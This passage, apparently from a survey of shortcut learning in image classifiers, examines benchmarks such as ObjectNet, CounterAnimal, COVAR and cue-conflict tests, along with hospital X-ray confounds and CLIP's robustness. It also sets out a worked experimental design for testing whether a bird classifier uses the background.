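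Adding more images of the same kind doesn't change effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) cites evidence that training on a random subset of a dataset changes a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same line. CLIP models, which learn to match web images to their captions, lie well above that line on several ImageNet variants. A later section examines why.

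A model that lies on the line may or may not use the intended features. Recht and colleagues show how such a line can arise without any shortcut. In their simple model, each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, accuracy is

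$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 1$, raising the mean difficulty from 0 to 0.5 lowers the accuracy of a classifier of skill 1.2 from 80% to 69%, and that of a classifier of skill 2 from 92% to 86%. The better classifier loses less, as with the real models. But if every model in a comparison relied on the same shortcut to a similar degree, the models could also all lie on one line, and each would have zero effective robustness.

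### Varying the scene deliberately

ObjectNet, a set of household photographs, varies background, rotation and viewpoint together. Barbu and colleagues built it by having crowd workers take pictures with a phone app. It has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of them also in ImageNet. The drop of 40 to 45 points cited earlier comes from the team's original tests in 2019.

*Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) pointed out that an ImageNet picture usually shows one object close up, while an ObjectNet picture often shows a cluttered room. This difference has little to do with ObjectNet's three planned changes. A classifier that gives a single answer may name a different object in the picture, and the benchmark counts that as an error. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 ObjectNet images from the categories the two datasets share, and gave six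 networks only the contents of the boxes.

Accuracy was about 20 to 30 points higher than on the full images, and for bananas it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. The gain over the scores Barbu and colleagues published was only 10 to 15 points, because Borji's networks did worse on the full images, possibly because his tests lacked the extra image processing used in the original ones. Even a gain of 25 points over the best published results would have left accuracy below that on ImageNet.

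The gain from cropping cannot all be attributed to removing the background, because cropping also removes competing objects and makes the labelled object larger in the network's input. Safety pins were the easiest category for almost all the models, and Borji noticed that most of these pictures show a single pin in someone's hand, at about the same distance from the camera. Borji also found many ObjectNet images that are hard even for people, so part of the remaining gap may not be due to flaws in the networks.

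### Moving to another hospital

The ObjectNet researchers chose what to vary, but when a hospital starts using a model developed elsewhere, the patients, machines and labelling rules can all change at once. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, separately and together. The scores below are the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

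| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The drop from the pooled test (0.931) to Indiana (0.815) overstates how much performance the network trained on both sources lost. At each hospital separately, this network was about as good as the one trained there alone. The pooled test was easier because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. If we pair each X-ray that shows pneumonia with each one that doesn't, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH in roughly three quarters of the pairs, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. A rule that used only the hospital scored 0.861.

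The networks could easily have used this rule. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place near the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also tell emergency X-rays from ward X-rays without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

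To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The rise is good evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers had changed only how well the hospital predicted the disease. The fall is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the margins of error of its two scores overlap.

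Studies of COVID-19 found the same kind of failure. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) report that their models were accurate on X-rays from sources they had trained on but performed poorly on those from new sources. They point to differences between X-ray machines and in how patients were positioned. Performance can also drop within a single institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from one institution, collected over different but overlapping periods. The model scored 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

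A test at a new hospital can also miss a shortcut. Zech and colleagues note that doctors everywhere use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move. A network that predicts pneumonia from signs of a portable scanner might do well at every hospital but still be of little use to a doctor.

### Keeping the photographs that a model gets wrong

Hendrycks and colleagues made ImageNet-A by keeping natural images that a chosen classifier got wrong. This produces a hard test set, but it also builds that classifier's weaknesses into the benchmark.

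Suppose two classifiers each get 200 of 1,000 photographs wrong, and 120 of these errors are on the same photographs. On a test set made from the first classifier's errors, the first scores 0% and the second scores 40%. A set made from the second classifier's errors reverses the scores, although the two are equally accurate on the original 1,000. If their errors were unrelated, they would both get only about 40 of the same photographs wrong. The actual number is 120, so they probably have a weakness in common. A test set made from one model's errors can help find such weaknesses, but it is a poor way to rank that model against others.

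### Animals in uncommon places

Researchers had mostly built the test sets on which CLIP models did so well with ImageNet classifiers in mind. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, suspected that these sets missed the shortcuts in CLIP's own training data, and they built CounterAnimal to look for them:

1. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife.
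2. They removed mislabelled or unclear pictures, including those in which the animal did not fill most of the frame.
3. They labelled the background of each remaining picture, for example as snow, grass or water.
4. They ran a CLIP model on the pictures and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the easy group, and the one with the lowest became the hard group.

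The final set has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The model correctly classified 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the groups, so that model's results can't show how general the effect is. They therefore tested many other models, and also repeated the construction using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the backgrounds. The last column gives the drop on that version.

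| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop | Drop when ResNet-50 chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, the model that chose the groups | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, filtered web data | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, filtered web data | 90.2% | 83.7% | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 27.7 |
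| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 12.7 |

Every CLIP model in the study did worse on the hard group, including models with other architectures and training data, so the weakness is not limited to the model used to choose the groups. That model had the largest drop, but part of the drop depended on the caption used in the selection. It shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points when Wang and colleagues averaged over 80 differently worded captions. In other models, the effect reversed for a few animals. For example, a CLIP ViT-B/16 was about 9 points more accurate on beavers in the hard group than in the easy one.

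Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to the shortcuts in CounterAnimal. The comparison has to account for overall accuracy, as effective robustness does. An ImageNet ViT-B/16 and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 both scored about 85% on the easy group, but the ImageNet model scored 75.0% on the hard group and the CLIP model 70.3%. On the version selected using ResNet-50, the ImageNet model scored 66.6% on the hard group, lower than the 71.6% scored by a CLIP model with similar easy accuracy. Wang and colleagues take this reversal as evidence that the two kinds of training data contain different shortcuts. The benchmark therefore cannot show that either family relies less on backgrounds in general.

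They also checked whether the easy backgrounds were the common ones by searching a large collection of web images for each animal's name and counting the backgrounds. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. For polar bears, they counted 17 pictures with snow and one with grass. The arctic fox was an exception, with 23 on snow and 26 on grass. These counts broadly fit the explanation, but they give only a rough idea of the training data because they come from at most 100 search results per animal.

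### Was the background to blame?

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) argues that CounterAnimal attributes too many errors to backgrounds. A flamingo standing in water differs from one flying across the sky in pose as well as background, so comparing accuracy on the two groups of photographs can't separate the effects of pose and background.

They developed a method to find which part of a picture a CLIP model's answer depends on. It groups the patches of an image by how similar their activations are, then blocks the network's attention to one group at a time. If $s$ is the match between the image and the predicted label, and $s_k$ is the match with group $k$ blocked, the importance of that group is

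$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}.$$

The researchers counted an error as background-driven if the important regions lay mostly outside an outline of the animal. For the other errors, they asked a language model whether the predicted and correct classes look alike, as a jaguar and a cheetah do.

On CounterAnimal, a CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, or about 2.0% of all easy images and 3.4% of all hard ones. These errors therefore account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the groups. Confusions between similar-looking classes made up 60.4% of all errors across the dataset.

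This is good evidence that the model seldom mistakes an animal for something that the background suggests. It is weaker evidence that the background doesn't matter, because the method measures support for the wrong answer. Suppose a polar bear's appearance contributes 3 points to "polar bear" and 3.5 to "brown bear", and snow adds 1 point to "polar bear". The model classifies the bear correctly on snow, by 4 to 3.5, but calls it a brown bear on grass, by 3.5 to 3. All the support for "brown bear" comes from the animal, so the method would count the error as a confusion between similar classes, even though the missing snow caused it. Some of the 60.4% could be errors of this kind.

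A better test would keep the animal the same and change only the background. To build such a test, COVAR, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 backgrounds, which gave 33,000 images. They then made 11 more versions of each image by changing its size, viewpoint, rotation, position or cropping, or by flipping it, for a total of 396,000 images. The table gives accuracy for three of the 18 models they tested, with the share of errors that were background-driven in brackets.

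| Version of the images | CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | CLIP ViT-L/14, filtered data | CLIP ViT-H/14, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% (15.6%) | 62.2% (15.7%) | 65.2% (15.9%) |
| Also rotated | 42.6% (16.0%) | 54.9% (14.5%) | 61.7% (15.4%) |
| Also upside down | 35.2% (14.2%) | 48.3% (15.2%) | 55.0% (14.9%) |
| Also a new viewpoint | 26.1% (16.8%) | 30.3% (17.1%) | 36.7% (16.8%) |
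| Also a different size | 25.0% (33.9%) | 32.6% (30.2%) | 39.3% (30.4%) |

Changing only the background of ImageNet pictures lowered the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points. The drop was over 50 points for some classes and almost zero for others. Backgrounds therefore seem to matter more than the small share of background-driven errors in CounterAnimal suggests. However, the editing model may also have distorted the objects or made the pictures look unnatural, which is a risk with all generated test images.

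Changing the viewpoint roughly halved accuracy but barely changed the share of background-driven errors. This is consistent with a network that recognizes objects only from familiar angles and isn't being misled by another cue. Changing the object's size lowered accuracy about as much but also roughly doubled that share, probably because a small object provides less evidence, which gives the background relatively more influence on the answer. If so, CounterAnimal may underestimate how much CLIP models depend on backgrounds in everyday photographs, because Wang and colleagues removed pictures in which the animal was small.

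## What do constructed and generated test images reveal?

Researchers who make their own test images can change one feature and leave the rest alone, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the model relies on that feature. COVAR does this with edited backgrounds. The conclusion also depends on how researchers change the feature. In the long dispute over whether networks rely on texture or shape, different manipulations have led to opposite conclusions about the same kind of network.

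### When shape and texture disagree

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects by shape or by texture. They first tested the networks on black silhouettes and line drawings of objects. The networks did much worse than people. But they had never seen such pictures in training, so the low scores might only mean that they handle unfamiliar kinds of image badly.

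The researchers therefore built images that look more like photographs but contain conflicting cues. They took 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures from 16 everyday categories, using only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 combinations, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. If a network names the shape's category in $n_s$ images and the texture's category in $n_t$, its shape bias is

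$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks rely on texture because it is enough for ImageNet. They cite a network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's overall shape, yet had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet images. When the researchers replaced the images' textures with the styles of random paintings and retrained the network, its score fell to 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

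The shape bias leaves out every image for which the network names neither the shape's category nor the texture's. Kim, Lee and colleagues point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures therefore gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Across the ImageNet models they tested, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so it matched neither in about three quarters of cases. When they allowed only preselected categories as answers, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with all 1,000 classes allowed and 40% with the restricted list.

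### Three objections to the test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the "texture" in these images also includes colour and pieces of shape, such as parts of a clock's outline. Kim and colleagues found signs of the same problem. When models recognised a class's texture well in these images, they tended to recognise that class from outlines or edges too.

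Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that adds up evidence from every location therefore receives more evidence for the texture. This objection has good support. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised models' shape bias, although the shapes had not changed. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves found a weaker texture bias when they filled silhouettes with texture on a white background.

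The last objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape. This is probably not the main reason for their answers, because Geirhos and colleagues told another group to ignore the shapes and choose the textures, and that group still showed a substantial shape bias. A simpler explanation is that many of the textures were hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues measured agreement between people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and found 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures.

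Kim and colleagues built a replacement that uses separate pictures to test shape on ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and texture on ten others, such as strawberries. The score depends on how high the right class ranks among all possible answers, so a model can score well on both cues or badly on both. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the right class for 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, which means this test leaves out far fewer answers than the one it replaces.

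### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues asked how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is missing, whereas a conflict test measures which cue the network follows when two cues disagree.

A network can follow texture whenever it conflicts with shape, yet lose no accuracy when texture is removed. Suppose that a cat's shape adds 3 points to "cat", its fur adds 4, and no other class scores more than 2. The network still answers "cat" without the fur (3 points) or without the shape (4 points). But if the image shows a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, and the skin adds 4 points to "elephant", the network answers "elephant" because it outscores "cat" by 4 to 3.

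Burgert and colleagues took 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories and altered each in four ways. They cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt overall shape. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges, and converted the picture to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

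| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 did fairly well on pictures with less texture but failed on most pictures with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The modern training procedure more than doubled the 28%, so the weakness does not come from the architecture alone. Networks trained on satellite photographs depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

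However, the shuffle was a stronger manipulation than the filter. In the researchers' own checks, the 6-by-6 shuffle reduced the measure of shape to 18% of its original value, while the filter reduced the measure of texture only to 52%. Some of the gap between 80% and 28% may therefore reflect this difference in strength. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that neither method removes a feature completely or without side effects.

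### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this by comparing manipulations that do equal damage. They described each image by a fixed set of measurements that involve no neural network, and found the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in unaltered images. Separability $J$ is the spread between the categories' averages divided by the spread within categories. The damage done by a manipulation is

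$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If separability falls from 4 to 1, for example, the damage is 0.75.

Jiang and colleagues used blurring to reduce texture and smooth warping to distort shape, each at many strengths. At equal levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blurring than under warping. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

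Matching is an improvement, but it may not be why the result reversed. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffling with warping, which keeps neighbouring parts of an object together and so may spare much of its local shape. Blurring also weakens edges, and in their own check it lowered one measure of edge structure to 0.79 and another to 0.57. They fitted the damage scale to 800 images, using up to 512 measurements per image, and computed the clean separability on the same images. With so many measurements, the fit probably picks up accidental details of these images, so a manipulation could score as damaging just because it disturbs those details.

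It is therefore hard to defend an unqualified claim that convolutional networks are, or are not, biased towards texture. Basic networks trained on ImageNet often follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and they lose most of their accuracy when small parts of an object are out of place. How much they need each cue in ordinary photographs depends on how researchers remove that cue and how much of it they remove.

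### Does a shape bias help on new images?

People also favor shape when they recognize objects in drawings and sculptures, so many researchers hoped that networks with a stronger shape bias would cope better with new conditions. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested this on 48 networks, all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, so that differences in architecture could not affect the comparison.

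Accuracy on test images similar to ImageNet's own fell as shape bias rose. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias was moderately correlated with higher accuracy on sketches and other renditions, but had no clear relation to accuracy on the other kinds of test. The adversarially trained networks did best on renditions and under adversarial attack when their shape bias was about 50%, and worse when it was higher or lower. None of the biases in the study predicted performance on every kind of test.

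A network's ability to classify images from fine detail alone was a better predictor of performance. Networks that could do this for some images tended to do better on everything except adversarial attacks. This fits the view that non-robust features help on ordinary images, though Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the test sets may share the same shortcuts. They also measured shape bias with the cue-conflict images, so flaws in that test could have hidden a stronger relationship between shape bias and performance.

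### Controlling the training data too

The networks in all these experiments had learned from photographs in which nobody had controlled how the cues occurred together. For *DiagViB-6*, Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) generated both the training and the test images, so they could set which shortcuts were available. Each image shows a handwritten digit with six properties that can vary independently: shape, texture, hue, lightness, size and position. The network has to predict one property while another serves as a possible shortcut.

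Suppose a model must name a digit (2, 3 or 4) and could use its colour (red, green or blue) as a shortcut. If all nine combinations are equally common in training, colour doesn't help predict the digit. If every 2 is blue, every 3 is red and every 4 is green, colour predicts it perfectly. Eulig and colleagues created cases between these extremes by adding training images that break the link between digit and colour, which they call generalisation opportunities. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. In every row except the first, it was tested on the combinations that were missing or rare in training.

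| Training images | Example of the result |
|---|---|
| All nine combinations, equally common | At least 99% for every property except texture (62%) |
| Three combinations, one for each value | 1% when predicting size with hue as the shortcut |
| Three, plus one, two or three more combinations | 19%, 42% and 53% on the same task |
| Three, plus the others in 5% of images | From 0% to 98% when predicting shape with hue as the shortcut |

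Guessing would score 33%, so a score near zero means that the network consistently used the shortcut. But with only three combinations, the training data doesn't show which property is intended. That row therefore measures which property the network tends to use, much like the cue-conflict test. The network used position as a shortcut for every other property and never used texture as one.

The other rows test whether a network uses evidence against the shortcut. When the training data included rare exceptions to the shortcut, the network usually did well, but only because it had seen every combination at least occasionally. It often failed on combinations missing from its training data, even when it had seen the same digit in a second colour.

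The researchers also tested whether a network applies what it learns about some classes to another. They always showed one digit in blue, while the other two appeared equally often in red and green. A person might infer that colour is irrelevant and recognise the first digit in red. Compared with training on three combinations, the ResNet-18 improved by only 2 points when predicting shape and by 27 points when predicting lightness, though the latter had a standard deviation of 21. Eulig and colleagues compare this to a dataset where school buses are always yellow but cars come in every colour. Their results suggest that the varied cars would not teach a network to recognise a red school bus.

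Although 5% exceptions were enough for these digits, the result doesn't carry over to photographs. Networks trained on Waterbirds, which also has about 5% exceptions, often fail on the rare groups. Waterbirds has 240 exceptions, while 5% of the 43,740 training images here is almost 2,200. Digits are also far easier to learn than kinds of bird. Eulig and colleagues regard success on their images as necessary for a good vision model, but not as proof that it will handle real images.

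### Editing photographs through their captions

Digits and colours are easy to control. To change real photographs, researchers can use a generative model, which also lets them search for cues that nobody had listed. In *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), for example, a captioning model describes a photograph, and a language model changes one element of the caption, such as the background or an adjective, but not the labelled object. An image generator then edits the photograph to match the new caption. The original and edited photographs should differ only in that element.

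The researchers started with 750 ImageNet photographs from 15 classes where networks tend to rely on context. As a control, they passed the photographs through the generator without changing the caption.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Reconstructed, caption unchanged | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| One element changed | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

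The reconstructions barely affected accuracy, so looking generated does not explain the fall of 4 to 8 points. In one edit, the dogs pulling a sled changed from huskies to schnauzers, and a ResNet-50 no longer recognised a dog sled.

The control cannot show whether an edit changed more than it should have. People rated the success of background edits at only 3.3 out of 5, partly because the generator sometimes altered the wrong region. In a small sample, they also judged the original label still plausible for 95% of the edited images. If the other 5% no longer show the labelled object, a model that was right on 80% of the originals would lose about 4 points of accuracy for that reason alone, which is as much as ConvNeXt's entire fall.

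### Searching for the hardest images

Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, automated the search for difficult images. They wanted images that differ more from ordinary test photographs than adversarial examples do, but less than sketches or cartoons do. For a class such as "dragonfly", the procedure works as follows:

1. Start with the caption "a photo of a dragonfly".
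2. Ask a language model for ten edited captions. Each adds another object, changes the dragonfly's appearance or changes the setting.
3. Discard captions with a perplexity above 80. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. A value of 80 means that each next word is, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 80 equally likely words.
4. Generate one image from each remaining caption.
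5. Discard images in which an object detector does not find a dragonfly.
6. Show the rest to a classifier, the surrogate, and keep the image on which its loss is highest.
7. Repeat from step 2 with that image's caption, preserving the earlier edits, for up to three rounds.

The perplexity filter keeps sentences that read naturally, so it can let through descriptions of scenes that would never occur. For example, a final caption might describe a dragonfly perched on a teacup against a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny planets.

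Sivakumar and colleagues report that classification accuracy fell by about 45%. The accuracy of vision-language models on questions about images fell by about 23%. The table shows the average accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers with three image generators.

| Generator | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 77.0% | 49.5% | 24.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69.3% | 45.8% | 21.8% |
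| PixArt-Σ | 61.3% | 40.5% | 21.3% |

The accuracy drops are much larger than those for LANCE, but harder to attribute to the models. Keeping the image with the highest loss lowers accuracy even if the edits have no effect. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of generated images wrong at random. Given ten images of the same object, it has a $1-0.9^{10} = 65\%$ chance of getting at least one wrong, and the procedure will usually keep a misclassified image. Accuracy on the selected images would be about 35% instead of 90%.

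As with ImageNet-A, this effect is strongest for the model used in the selection, but Sivakumar and colleagues found that other models also do badly on the same images. They ran the search with six surrogates, and accuracy fell each time. The six searches often selected the same edits. For 569 images, for example, the version with a hot-air balloon was the hardest for every surrogate. Three models not used in the selection were 11.9 points less accurate on those images than on the rejected versions from the same round. Both groups had the same generator and number of edits, so this gap is better evidence of a shared weakness than the overall fall in accuracy.

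Generator artefacts are another possible cause. Sivakumar and colleagues found that accuracy fell by no more than 1 point on images made from unedited captions, so models can handle ordinary generated pictures. But a generator is more likely to distort or omit an object when the caption also includes planets and a teacup, and this control does not test for that. In the table, accuracy after one round varied by almost 16 points between generators, which suggests that the choice of generator matters too. A better control would use captions with the same number of edits and pick one of the images at random.

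The detector is meant to remove images without the labelled object, but it makes many mistakes. When people checked 699 images from the three rounds, made without the detector step, they found that the detector wrongly rejected 99 and wrongly passed 79. About 16% of the images it passed did not show the object. Selecting images by loss can make this worse, because a picture without a dragonfly will usually have a high loss for the label "dragonfly". If each of eight remaining images had an independent 16% chance of lacking the object, there would be a 75% chance that at least one lacked it. Images of the same object probably share errors, which would lower that figure, but people would still need to check the search's final images. The hot-air balloon result has the same weakness, since a missing object would mislead all nine models.

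A correctly labelled image can still be a misleading test of features. Edits that added another object reduced accuracy the most, but as with ObjectNet, a model may have named another object in the picture.

Generating test images from captions is better at suggesting weaknesses than at measuring them or identifying their cause. The generator makes a new picture from each caption, so the images don't come in pairs that differ in only one respect. To find out whether hot-air balloons mislead a classifier, researchers would need to compare images with and without a balloon that are otherwise identical.

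### A worked design: does a bird classifier use the background?

Suppose a team wants to know whether a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds uses the background, and how much of that use is due to its training data.

The team cuts 2,000 waterbirds and 2,000 landbirds out of photographs and collects 2,000 water backgrounds and 2,000 land backgrounds. Because the numbers are equal, "landbird" is not a good default answer, whereas in Waterbirds it is. The team then combines the same birds and backgrounds into four training sets that differ only in pairing, with the background matching the bird in 50%, 80%, 95% or 100% of the images. On each set, the team trains five networks from random starting values, each with a different seed. A second group starts from a network trained on ImageNet, which may already associate certain birds with certain backgrounds.

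For the test, the team uses 500 new birds of each kind and new backgrounds. Each bird appears at the same size and in the same place in every version of its picture. Each background appears behind one waterbird and one landbird, so a background that simply makes birds hard to see affects matching and mismatching pictures equally. The accuracies in this table are invented, for a network trained with 95% matching backgrounds:

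| Version of each test picture | What it is for | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | Starting point | 92% |
| Bird cut out and pasted back | Damage from cutting and pasting | 92% |
| Matching background | First half of the pair | 92% |
| A different matching background | Effect of any new background | 92% |
| Mismatching background | Second half of the pair | 77% |
| Plain grey | Recognition without a background | 91% |

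The pasted-back version serves the same purpose as the reconstructions in LANCE. The team also needs to check the edges of the cut-outs, because a thin blue rim around a gull would reveal where it was photographed. If a separate classifier can tell waterbirds from landbirds by the rim alone, the team has to trim the outlines further. The team chooses the test birds at random, not by whether a model gets them wrong. Pasted birds can still look odd, so the team would want to confirm any effect on natural photographs such as those in CounterAnimal.

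People then judge every test bird on its matching, mismatching and grey backgrounds. Many people do not know which species count as waterbirds, so the team shows them labelled photographs of two species and asks which one the bird belongs to. They answer with a written name or "cannot tell", and no one sees the same bird twice. Each picture gets three judgements, for a total of 9,000, so 30 people make 300 each. If most people fail to identify the bird in one version, the team removes all versions of that bird to keep the pairs complete. The team also reports how much the mismatching background lowers people's accuracy.

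The main measure compares the two halves of each pair:

$$B = \frac{n_{\text{match only}} - n_{\text{mismatch only}}}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of birds, and the other two numbers count the birds the network gets right on only one of the backgrounds. If it gets 165 of the 1,000 birds right only on the matching background and 15 right only on the mismatching one, $B$ is 15 points. The margin of error on $B$ is about 2.5 points for that network, and comparing the five seeds shows how much $B$ varies between training runs. If $B$ is 2 points for networks trained with 50% matching backgrounds, the correlation in the training data accounts for about 13 of the 15 points.

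The grey backgrounds need a separate measure, because a two-way guess is right half the time. Burgert and colleagues correct for guessing with

$$\frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

With the matching background as the original, the invented network's score is $(91-50)/(92-50) = 98\%$. A test that only removed the background would suggest that the network hardly uses it, but the results on mismatching backgrounds show that the background can still outweigh the bird in the network's prediction. More pictures of birds might do little for such a network, because it already recognises the birds. If accuracy on grey backgrounds were 60% instead, the corrected score would be 24%, and the team would first have to find out whether the network had learned to recognise the birds at all.

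## Do large models trained on web data still rely on the wrong features?

Most of the networks described so far learned from no more than about a million labelled photographs. The web has pictures of gulls on beaches, in car parks and on coffee mugs, so the background should be a poor guide to the bird for a model that learns from hundreds of millions of web images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known evidence for this view. OpenAI compared a CLIP model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet's test images, but CLIP scored 72.3% on ObjectNet's household photographs, against 32.6% for the ResNet, and 60.2% on black-and-white sketches, against 25.2%. The gap was widest on ImageNet-A, at 77.1% against 2.7%, but that test is biased against the ResNet because it consists of photographs that a similar network got wrong.

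### Varied data or familiar test images?

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in the size and source of its training data, its use of captions, and its loss. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* tested these differences separately and traced nearly all of CLIP's extra robustness to the source of the images. In one experiment, the researchers recovered the original captions of about 460,000 ImageNet photographs and trained models on the captioned photographs using CLIP's method. These models were no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers of the same accuracy, so captions alone do not explain the gain.

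Varied training images could help in two ways. They might teach a model what dogs look like in general, so that it recognises a dog in a style absent from its training data. Or the training set might include many sketches of dogs, in which case a test on sketches no longer tests the model on unfamiliar images.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP does well on shifted test sets because its training data contains similar images (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2024). They removed the web images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's training images do, then trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some of the shifted test sets but stayed high overall, so close matches to the test images can't be the main explanation.

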